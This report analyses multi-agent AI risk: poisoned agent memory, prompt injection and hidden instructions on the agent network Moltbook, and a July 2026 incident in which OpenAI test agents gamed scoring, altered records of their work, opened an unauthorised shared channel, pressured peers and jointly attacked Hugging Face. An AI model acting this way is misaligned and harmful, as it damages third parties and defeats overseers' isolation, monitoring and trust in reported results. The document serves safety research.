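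Good norms can also disappear because agents don't store them. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent warned another, Mira, that a researcher was probing their files. Mira said it would refuse such requests in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of this policy in its memory files. In another case, Ash recognised an impostor who had taken its owner's display name. When the impostor opened a new private channel, Ash could not see the earlier conversation, accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory files on request.

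### Labels and separate instructions

Of the proposed remedies, recording the source of each memory (its provenance) has the best experimental support. Zhan and colleagues built a complete system in which one model wrote memories and acted on them while another labelled each memory by its source. The system took the prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases without labels and in none with them. It completed almost the same number of permitted tasks either way, 139 without labels and 140 with them. In the invented office, such a label would show that the rule about zeros came from the agent and not from the manager.

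The system needs a reliable record of who said what when it writes a memory. A label also cannot restore information the agent never stored, and missing information was a common reason for failing permitted tasks in these tests. Asking the writing model to preserve sources helps, but less reliably. Models required to store the claim upgraded 55.8% of unauthorised claims, compared with 9.9% when the prompt also told them to preserve the source.

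Keeping facts separate from instructions would prevent the last rewrite in the office, in which a private note became company procedure. An owner could do this by making the instruction file read-only and letting the agent write only to its memory file. Telling agents how to treat their memories is a weaker form of the same remedy. Shao, Ren and colleagues instructed the agent to use its memories only as reference and to decide for itself. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, well short of the original 99.4%.

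An accurate memory can still influence decisions to which it is irrelevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as thrift or impatience in agents' memory, then gave the agents tasks where these were irrelevant. The preferences worsened the agents' choice of tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke this failure, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower. Neither warnings in the prompt nor relevance filters fully solved the problem.

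### Expiry dates and original records

An expiry date forces someone to reconsider a rule instead of inheriting it indefinitely. The evidence that expiry dates help is indirect. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed to answer 306 questions about changing facts and preferences. The model failed 36, and AI judges attributed 16 of those failures to losing track of the current state. Removing old entries could prevent some of these 16 failures, but together they affected only about 5% of the questions.

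Expiry would also remove useful rules, including safety rules learned from rare incidents. If each use of a rule postpones its expiry, the rule about zeros will never expire, because the agent uses it every week. Renewal should instead depend on checking the source again, which here means asking the manager.

Keeping the original records lets an agent check what happened. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between storing whole cases and summarising them, the agents mostly kept the cases and were about twice as accurate as agents forced to summarise. Wang and colleagues let agents derive advice from past records for each task and discard the advice afterwards. These agents completed an average of 59.9% of tasks across nine combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 53.5% for agents that used only the records and 49.0% for agents that stored only derived rules.

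Both studies measured task success, not compliance with rules. Original records would preserve the accounts agent's admission that it had not asked the manager. But they would also preserve the trick, and agents in Vaid's experiments often copied a cheat they could see, even after a reviewer had rejected it.

### Review and rollback

Review works best before an entry reaches a store that others read. Shao, Ren and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B refused 7.3% of the time. When the prompt told it to assess the project's safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time, which still let almost a third of the malicious projects through. A reviewer should also approve a fixed copy rather than a link, since the constitution in *Agents of Chaos* became dangerous only after Ash had saved the link to it.

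Rollback means restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how far the memory has moved from a trusted reference record, which could help an owner decide when to restore it. But restoring one file leaves copies of the bad rule in running sessions, other agents' notes and the records of work done under it.

A simple calculation shows why those records matter. Suppose that each week a bad rule in memory has a chance *d* of being deleted, and that when it is absent, an agent has a chance *r* of deriving it again from old records. In the long run, the rule is in force for a share

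*r*/(*r* + *d*)

of the time. With *d* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.3, that is 60%. Doubling the chance of deletion lowers it only to 43%. If agents can no longer derive the rule, *r* is 0 and the first deletion is final.

In the office, the manager would therefore have to delete the note and also mark the old payments with zeros as mistakes. Provenance makes this much easier because it shows which payments the agent made under the rule and which other agents copied it.

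## What the agent-only network Moltbook showed

Researchers set up most of the groups described so far and chose what the agents would do. Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in late January 2026, gave outsiders their first view of a large population of agents with thousands of different owners. It works like Reddit, with posts grouped by topic into communities called submolts, but only agents may write and vote.

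### How agents joined and why they came back

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. Its owner has it install a skill for using the site. The agent registers with a single request, and the owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The skill also instructs the agent to schedule a task that runs every 30 minutes, in which it fetches a file from Moltbook's server and follows the instructions there. The file has the agent read recent posts and suggests that it comment or write something.

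Moltbook's server is the largest hub in the network because all agents with the default settings take instructions from the same file on it. They check the file about every half hour, so whoever controls it can reach all of them within that time.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes to them between 27 January and 9 March, then compared activity before and after each change. New limits and filters changed behaviour at once, and a redesign of the timer file halved daily posts. A general recommendation to upvote good posts had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. Activity was also changing for other reasons, so these comparisons may overstate the effect of any one change.

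### Accounts, agents and owners

Moltbook soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that it found a database that gave outsiders full read and write access to the site's data. The database held 1.5 million access tokens, but Wiz counted only about 17,000 people behind the accounts, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing stopped one person from registering agents in bulk with a script.

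Most of these accounts never wrote anything. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers almost 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months. In that time, 184,909 agents, about 12% of the registered accounts, wrote at least one post or comment. Activity peaked at around 124,000 agents a week during the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. In early October the site still received about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of new agents a day became active.

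If the number of owners at the peak was close to Wiz's count, each owner had about seven active agents on average. Agents with the same owner may share a purpose and much of their prompt, so the population contained far fewer independent agents than it seemed to.

Large companies took an early interest. Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). OpenAI had hired the creator of OpenClaw a month earlier. *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive said in October that the company wants billions of its Muse agents to work together in a network. Moltbook has shrunk, but much larger populations of agents may follow.

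### Why the rates of hostile content differ

Four teams measured hostile content on Moltbook in its first weeks. The earliest result came from Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam. The other three studies are *Humans welcome to observe* (2026), by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues; *When Agents Talk* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs; and *Agents in the Wild* (2026), by Zhang, Mei and colleagues.

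| Study | Sample | Classifier | Hostile content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simula | 19,802 posts, 28–31 January | Text patterns | 2.6% of posts had hidden instructions for agents |
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts, to 31 January | GPT-5.2, checked against 381 posts labelled by people | 18.58% toxic, manipulative or malicious |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 28 January–13 February | A language model, with human review of about 400 posts | 18.28% toxic, manipulative or malicious |
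| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, 28 January–5 February | Keywords | 15,915 attacks, about 3% of content |

The rates differ mainly because the teams counted different things. Simula looked for instructions to agents, while the two rates above 18% also include insults and emotional pressure. Those two studies agree less than their similar totals suggest. 10a Labs called 12.88% of posts manipulative and 3.7% toxic, while Jiang and colleagues called 6.71% manipulative and 10.44% toxic. 10a Labs warns that its manipulative class may be too broad, and its reviewers disagreed with the classifier most often on that class. The two studies agree most closely on the worst class, which covers scams, stolen credentials and malware, at 1.48% in one and 1.43% in the other, although their samples overlap.

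Definitions also affect the most quoted result from *Agents in the Wild*, that social engineering made up 31.9% of attacks and prompt injection only 3.7%. Social engineering here means persuasion, such as telling agents to free themselves from human control. But Zhang and colleagues put another 61.5% of attacks in a separate class, API injection, for posts that contain ready-made commands to the site's programming interface. Simula's main example of prompt injection, a hidden request to upvote a post and follow an account, was written as commands of this kind. If prompt injection and API injection are counted together, they are about twice as common as social engineering and make up about 2.1% of all content, close to Simula's rate.

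A few accounts could also change these rates a lot. On 31 January, two accounts that probably had the same operator published 7,179 spam posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute just after 16:00 UTC. Jiang and colleagues found that the harmful share of posts peaked at 66.71% in that hour, probably because of this spam. If 10a Labs's classifier marked all 7,179 posts as harmful, leaving them out would lower its rate from 18.28% to 15.6%. The spam also included 1,884 posts with hidden instructions, about 4% of the site's total posts by the end of January. Riegler and Gautam's sample contained fewer than half of the site's posts, and only 60 from one of the two accounts, so a different sample could easily have given a higher rate than 2.6%.

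### Did hostile posts attract more attention?

Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts had an average score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for normal posts, and received about twice as many comments. They conclude that the site's ranking amplifies attacks.

Four posts that called on agents to awaken or rebel account for much of the difference. Together they had almost 2.8 million points. Even if all 15,915 attacks were posts rather than comments, these four would have more than half of the points. The others would average at most 136 points, or about 2.6 times the normal score.

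The scores are also poor evidence of what agents liked. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, but the data contain only 27,269 agents, so scripts or bulk accounts probably cast most of the votes. Another post explained a flaw that let one agent vote many times at once. It is also uncertain whether votes changed what agents wrote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that later posts did not adapt to upvotes and comments, while Feng and colleagues concluded from a weaker comparison that they did.

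### Risky instructions and warnings

Agents on a forum also give one another ordinary advice, some of it risky. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts for words such as "run", "must" and "how to", and found at least one in 18.4% of them. This figure is close to 10a Labs's 18.28% only by coincidence, since most advice that contains these words is harmless.

Manik and Wang then sorted 5,712 comments by keywords. Most were neutral, and of the rest, more endorsed a post than warned against it. But warnings, with phrases such as "unsafe" or "don't do this", were more common under posts that contained instructions than under other posts. They see this as an early form of social regulation.

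The result is encouraging, since warnings sometimes curbed cheating in Vaid's experiments. However, a comment on a command is more likely to use the word "unsafe" than a comment on a poem, even if its writer isn't trying to enforce a norm. The study also has no data on whether a warning stopped anyone from following the advice.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents defended less well against outright attacks. Of the responses to attack posts, 7.5% were warnings or reports, 4.9% complied, and 17.0% discussed the attack as an interesting philosophical idea. The agents that wrote compliant replies may not have taken any other action.

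### A live test with planted links

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes a test of whether posts could make agents act. The security team published posts that led agents to a harmless web page, then counted the visits. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries.

The hardest part for Zenity Labs was getting its posts noticed. Cryptocurrency spam pushed new posts out of view within minutes, and the site suspended accounts that posted repetitive content, so Zenity Labs used many accounts, varied its posts and upvoted them itself. In preliminary laboratory tests, agents had mostly ignored posts that looked like simple prompt injections.

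The test gives better evidence of influence than any count of hostile posts, because the team planted the links and recorded what followed. But the number of addresses that opened the links may not match the number of agents, since several agents can share an address, and a curious person or a search engine's crawler could also have opened the page. Because nobody knows how many agents read the posts, the result cannot be converted into a success rate like those in the controlled experiments. Opening a link is also normal for a browsing agent, and an agent that opens one might still refuse to run a harmful command.

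Zenity Labs saw other agents publish variations of its posts, which may have passed the message on to more agents, but it did not measure how often this happened. It found no large-scale collaboration among agents acting on their own.

### The case against an agent society

In Moltbook's first weeks, agents founded a religion based on crustaceans, wrote manifestos against humanity and seemed to invent a private language. Later studies give three reasons to doubt that a society was forming.

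Agents barely conversed. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1% of 148,273 pairs of interacting agents had replied in both directions, that 88.8% of comments answered the original post directly, and that no thread went deeper than four levels of replies. In a much larger sample, Zerhoudi and colleagues measured 3.3% reciprocity, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. They also found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads and that 64.6% of comments neither supported nor disputed anything in the post. The timer may explain some of this, because an agent that fetches the newest posts on every visit has little reason to reopen an old discussion.

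People were also behind many of the posts. The exposed database let anyone post as any agent, and owners could always dictate posts word for word. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. A timer should produce regular gaps and a low score, while a person stepping in at irregular times should produce a high one. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). Li also could not trace any of six viral phenomena to a clearly autonomous agent.

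These shares are less certain than they look. Moltbook's instructions told agents to post "when you have something to share", so an agent could post irregularly without any human prompting. A script run by a person could post with perfect regularity. The site also went offline for about 44 hours during the study. If that outage counts as a gap between posts, an agent with 20 other gaps of exactly four hours would score about 1.4 and seem human-influenced.

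Li's check on the method has a similar weakness. After the outage, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that closely supervised agents returned first, but the outage itself may have made their timing look irregular.

Other evidence points to human involvement. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that the most prolific manipulators were following instructions from people. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although agents would show the same pattern if they ran on computers that their owners switched off at night. De Marzo and colleagues argue that there was far too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. They are probably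 right, but scripts could still have produced some of it.

The last reason is that models learned from human writing, which includes many forum arguments, invented religions and stories about rebellious machines. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents shared beliefs or only reproduced such patterns. Researchers could test such an objection in the naming game by varying the conditions, but nobody could do that with a religion that appeared once.

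These doubts seriously weaken claims that the agents formed a society, but they do much less to weaken claims that the site was dangerous. As 10a Labs points out, a malicious instruction can do the same harm whether a person or an agent wrote it. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2026) that the spectacle was "mostly performative" and partly faked, but still a live demonstration of risks that security researchers had warned about.

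### Human-like patterns in the crowd

Across the whole site, Moltbook looks more like a human forum. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts attracted most of the comments and a few submolts attracted most of the posts, as on Reddit. As a post aged, new comments slowed in much the same way as on Twitter. To see these patterns, they first had to remove posts flooded with spam, which held about half of the comments they had stored.

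The agents' voting was less like that of humans. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, while on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested and rejected four explanations for this difference, including downvotes and the author's reputation. Zenity Labs noticed that a second upvote from the same agent cancels the first, while a second comment adds to the total. This might help explain the difference, since agents kept revisiting the same popular posts, some of which stayed at the top of the feed for more than two weeks.

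Longer observation also weakens the claim that agents never held real discussions. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments consisted entirely of direct replies to the post. The typical discussion reached a depth of three, and few went beyond seven. Some threads therefore went deeper than four levels, but larger discussions grew wider rather than deeper.

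The two accounts are compatible, because a crowd can show human-like statistics without lasting relationships. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studies thousands of agents that began using a small public wiki in June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. A simple rule, that agents copy whatever they happen to see, reproduced most of the group's structure, including the uneven numbers of agents that met on each page.

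De Marzo, Marin and Garcia conclude from the uneven attention on Moltbook that the network has no epidemic threshold, so misinformation could spread through its hubs to the whole population however rarely agents pass it on. The hubs are a real concern, but this conclusion is too strong. It relies on a result for very large networks in which the variation in agents' numbers of links has no limit. Their data mostly concern comments and subscribers, and over the full eight months, a distribution with a limited variance fits the comments better.

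### From a post to another agent's act

The Moltbook data are good evidence of what attackers tried and how much visible response they got. They are less direct evidence of exposure to attacks, because they record what agents wrote, not what agents read. They also cannot establish that one agent's post caused another agent to act.

Zhang and colleagues found the same command for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 agent names. They attribute the repetition to a single operation, although on a chart it could look like an instruction spreading from agent to agent. Agents may also write similar things because they run on the same model or have fetched the same file from Moltbook's server. The researchers also found 572 strings that looked like access keys. Some agents may have revealed real keys because another agent asked, but others may have posted them by mistake or made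 them up.

Moltbook's operator could separate these explanations by hiding a harmless test post from a random half of the agents and comparing what the two halves did next. A record of what each agent had read would also help. The wiki's history was close to such a record, because it preserved what was on the page before each agent wrote.

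## The July 2026 incident among OpenAI's evaluation agents

In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a shared channel and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to. Unlike the researchers who studied Moltbook, the investigators could see much of what the agents had read, along with the agents' written reasoning.

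*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report on the same day.

### Isolated agents and impossible tasks

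The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI began launching them on 7 July and ran tens of thousands in total. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the test was meant to measure their full abilities. Each agent had its own isolated computer, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal store.

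The test's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw cannot be used to get the flag, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the shared channel. On average, each unsolved task came up there almost 50 times as often as each of the others.

Agents had left messages in the store before. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May wrote a note asking others for a file it could not get. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed the store. Engineers rebuilt it, which erased the messages, but the leaders of the response did not understand what the messages meant. Agents had a new channel running by 8 July. The research model had trained while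 the old channel was in use, and OpenAI thinks this training sometimes rewarded improvised communication. If so, erasing the messages did not remove the model's tendency to write them.

### From a request for help to a division of labour

The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible. It noticed that other agents were using the same store and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that started the board thought they had all discovered messaging at the same time, and did not realise that it had inspired the others.

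Questions were very common on the first evening, but messages that shared information or ideas soon became the most common kind. Wijk and colleagues counted about 37,400 of them sent by the end of 13 July, compared with about 19,300 questions or requests, 6,700 results and 3,800 messages that coordinated work.

Within hours, the agents found a way to work out any flag without using the specified flaw. But they had read the test's published paper and believed a grader would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days on a problem that did not exist. The mistake was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others its score.

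About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget for work. The founder gave a file of notes to this agent, which became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. In much of this work, agents tried to mislead the scoring and alter the records of what agents had done.

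### Home-made rules

The agents developed their own rules for sharing work. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and an "owner" was responsible for a shared item. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write the file. The teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, waited in case anyone vetoed, and then restored the file. The owner later thanked it.

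Other cases went less smoothly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and agents sometimes ignored a HOLD. When one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. The signatures gave the board a way to verify who sent an instruction, but not whether the sender had the authority to give it.

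The rules kept agents from interfering with one another, but they also began to replace the limits of the original task. An agent that had obtained login details for a cloud service noted no HOLDs on using them and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to.

### Recruiters

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed long-running agents as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. In an early case, an agent tried a risky test at another's urging and never reported back. The others concluded that it would not return and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

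When one agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, a recruiter insisted that it honour the commitment, because its own score was already lost and the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it. It appears to have agreed, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

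The false belief about the grader made this pressure more effective. Agents that had seen a flag obtained by cheating thought they could no longer pass, so they believed they had little to lose.

### How the attack spread

Agents turned to Hugging Face to look for information about how the test was scored. The first began trying to get access on 10 July. Early the next morning, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's systems, and another confirmed it and told the others on the board. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part by then. Hundreds more switched to the attack during the day, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined quickly.

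This figure covers only agents that had found the board at least four hours before the attack, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. About 58% of all 1,200 agents that used the board joined the attack. Some of the others may have finished before it started, but nobody has published a breakdown.

Early on 12 July, many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, so no one can say whether the group would have stopped by itself. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July.

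### The reasons agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
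| An assignment or the division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most agents gave reasons connected to passing the test, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. Agents may also have followed their peers without writing that they did.

The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, many agents called it unintended or unauthorised, and Wijk and colleagues found none that concluded it was part of the test. One agent acknowledged that it was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

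A few agents refused to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the attack "clearly unethical". Others held back or went ahead depending on what their peers said. One agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked the board for consent or a veto, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after a peer wrote GO and set a six-minute deadline.

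None of the agents is known to have alerted a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They estimate that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the board's messages, so their picture of the board is fairly complete. However, OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for use of the board or signs of the intrusion, so the investigators had no comparison group of agents that never found the board.

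The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although it was one of the two models involved in the incident. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had lied.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls.

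The investigators could not run the main research model, which is the most serious limit for the question of ecosystem risk. So they could reconstruct what happened with the board, but not test what the same agents would have done without it.

### What the agents would have done alone

OpenAI names four behaviours that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. A single agent can show the first two. On 8 May, before any board existed, an agent working alone on a blocked task tried and failed to get internet access it was not supposed to have.

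Later work also points to the dispositions of individual agents. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the incident, reports that nearly all agents attempted to cheat, although many suspected they were in a test. OpenAI found that giving agents ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Both results concern conditions that a tester could vary for one agent at a time.

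Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 agents that used it were therefore not a representative sample, and they made up only 6% of the total even if OpenAI launched as few as 20,000. This makes the figure of over 90% weak evidence of how a typical agent would respond to the same invitation.

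The disposition may also include a readiness to contact other agents. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, agents asked others for help much more often when the system prompt said they had been trained to collaborate. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduced the first step of the incident and found that agents began to coordinate when one line in their configuration listed a shared message board. These results fit OpenAI's explanation that the behaviour grew out of training agents to work together.

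### What the group added

The clearest benefit of working as a group was pooled knowledge. One agent's discovery was available to hundreds of others, and an agent whose budget was running out could leave its work to a successor. Some experiments were worth running only in a group, because their results arrived after the agent that ran them had stopped. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. They add that this is hard to establish without further experiments, and that the group never achieved its main goal of finding a general way past the scorer.

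Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. According to Anderson, they found about as many flaws as independent agents that processed the same amount of text. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, where speed is important and agents can use each other's findings to decide where to look.

Peer influence is much harder to measure. The essay *The Hugging Face cascade* compares the attack to a revolution in which each person joins after seeing enough others join. It estimates that participation took about ten hours to rise from 20% to 90%. In its simulations, the same rise took about 20 minutes if every agent needed to see the same number of others join first, and about 13 hours if that number varied widely among agents. The essay concludes that the agents differed in how readily they joined.

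The data are too limited to show that the agents were following one another. Participation would also rise from 20% to 90% in ten hours if each agent outside the attack had a 19% chance of joining every hour, regardless of what the others did. The agents had no running count of participants, and new discoveries kept making the attack look more useful, which could also explain why more of them joined. Controlled experiments can more easily separate the influence of other agents from the usefulness of the behavior. Vaid's did this for copied cheating, and *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) set out to do it with cheating, honest and silent teammates.

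The large number of agents made a rare act likely. If only one agent in 5,000 would ever start a message board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents would do so is about 98%. Through a shared channel, that agent's initiative reached 1,200 agents, when it would otherwise have affected only the agent's own run.

The group therefore probably affected what the agents could do more than how likely they were to try to cheat. Testing this would require running the same tasks with the channel closed, and again with a channel that passed on discoveries but hid what other agents were doing. OpenAI has deactivated the research model and closed it to its own researchers, so for now nobody can run this comparison on the agents that carried out most of the attack.

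## How assessing a population differs from assessing a model

OpenAI used one lesson from the July incident to create a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did. The test examines the disposition that led agents to the message board, but it does not measure what a thousand such agents would do after one of them found a way to contact the rest.

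### What a model-level assessment measures

Developers publish their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. Capability tests measure what the model could do, such as help someone make a known chemical weapon. Refusal tests present harmful requests, in a single message or over a conversation, and harmless ones that the model should answer. Injection tests place hostile instructions in material the model reads while coding or browsing. In a behavioural audit, another program puts the model in set scenarios and looks for deception, ignored constraints and cooperation with misuse.

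Anthropic lists its multi-agent tests under capabilities, next to software engineering and mathematics. Some evidence about interaction came from monitoring the model's work inside the company, which revealed very rare cases where the model launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents that recently came to light in cybersecurity evaluations.

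The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risk. Its definition ties this risk to a model's high-impact capabilities and to harm that can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products built on it. Interaction between agents could spread such harm, but the definition does not mention it.

### Why results for single agents do not add up

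OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an automated test, up from 96.23%. If 1,000 agents each read one such attack and fail independently, the chance that at least one obeys is still about 88%. In practice, agents running the same model tend to fail together, and the damage depends on what they can access.

A small calculation shows how much a group's behaviour can differ from that of its members working alone. Suppose a tester approves any agent that breaks a certain rule in less than 5% of its tasks, and every agent in a large group breaks it in 2% of tasks when working alone. In the group, the agents work in rounds, and each starts by reading the latest work of one or two randomly chosen colleagues. An agent that sees a forbidden shortcut in that work breaks the rule 10% of the time if the shortcut is labelled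 as rejected, and 90% of the time if it is labelled as accepted. The table shows how often agents break the rule in the long run.

| Label on shortcuts | Agent alone | Reads one colleague | Reads two colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 2% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Accepted | 2% | 16.7% | 88.9% |

Each agent stays within the tester's limit when tested alone, and so does the group while the label is "rejected". Changing the label to "accepted" makes the group fail, and adding a second link per agent makes the failure far worse. With the "accepted" label and one link per agent, each shortcut causes an average of 0.88 more in the next round, so copying alone would die out. A second link raises that average to as much as 1.76.

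Other features of the group matter as much. In the worst case in the table, the rate is 5.5% in the second round, 21% in the fourth and 82% in the eighth, so a short test would miss most of the problem. Replacing half of the agents with a model that never breaks the rule lowers the overall rate by much more than half, from 89% to about 7%. When each agent reads one other agent's work, limiting the record to work that passed a check raises the rate from 17% to 80%, if shortcuts always pass the check and honest work passes half the time.

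A tester could measure the 10% and the 90% on a single agent by showing it a record with a planted shortcut. This test takes few resources and is much more informative than one with an empty record. But the tester would still need to know how the real agents connect and what their record contains.

Anthropic found a similar gap in an experiment where groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so all the models would have done extremely well on a model-level test of judgement. After group discussion, the majority was right in about 85% of cases with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models.

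### Frameworks for assessing populations

Several research groups have proposed ways to think about such failures, with very different amounts of evidence. Campbell and Knight, of Scale AI, rely on argument. Their risk matrix has a tier called "collectives" for systems of interacting agents, in which no single user's intent explains the outcome. They consider Moltbook the first major example. They also claim that risk grows geometrically with interactions, but they do not measure this, and most of the 1.5 million agents they cite never posted.

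In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) sort risks by the number of agents involved: two to five at the micro level, dozens or hundreds at the meso level, and a whole population at the macro level. They call this taxonomy "conceptual and preliminary" and leave experiments for later. It is also not fully consistent. By their definition, single-model evaluations cannot reveal an emergent systemic risk, yet their micro level includes flattering users and pretending to be aligned, both of which a tester can observe in one model.

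*Agentic Microphysics*, by the same five researchers, moves these two problems to a separate single-agent level. The paper is more about method than classification. Pierucci and colleagues propose choosing a risk, writing down the local rules that might cause it, and running agents under those rules to see whether it appears. A researcher would then test changes to the rules and compare the results with data from real deployments. These further steps are needed because a simulation can produce the expected pattern for the wrong reason.

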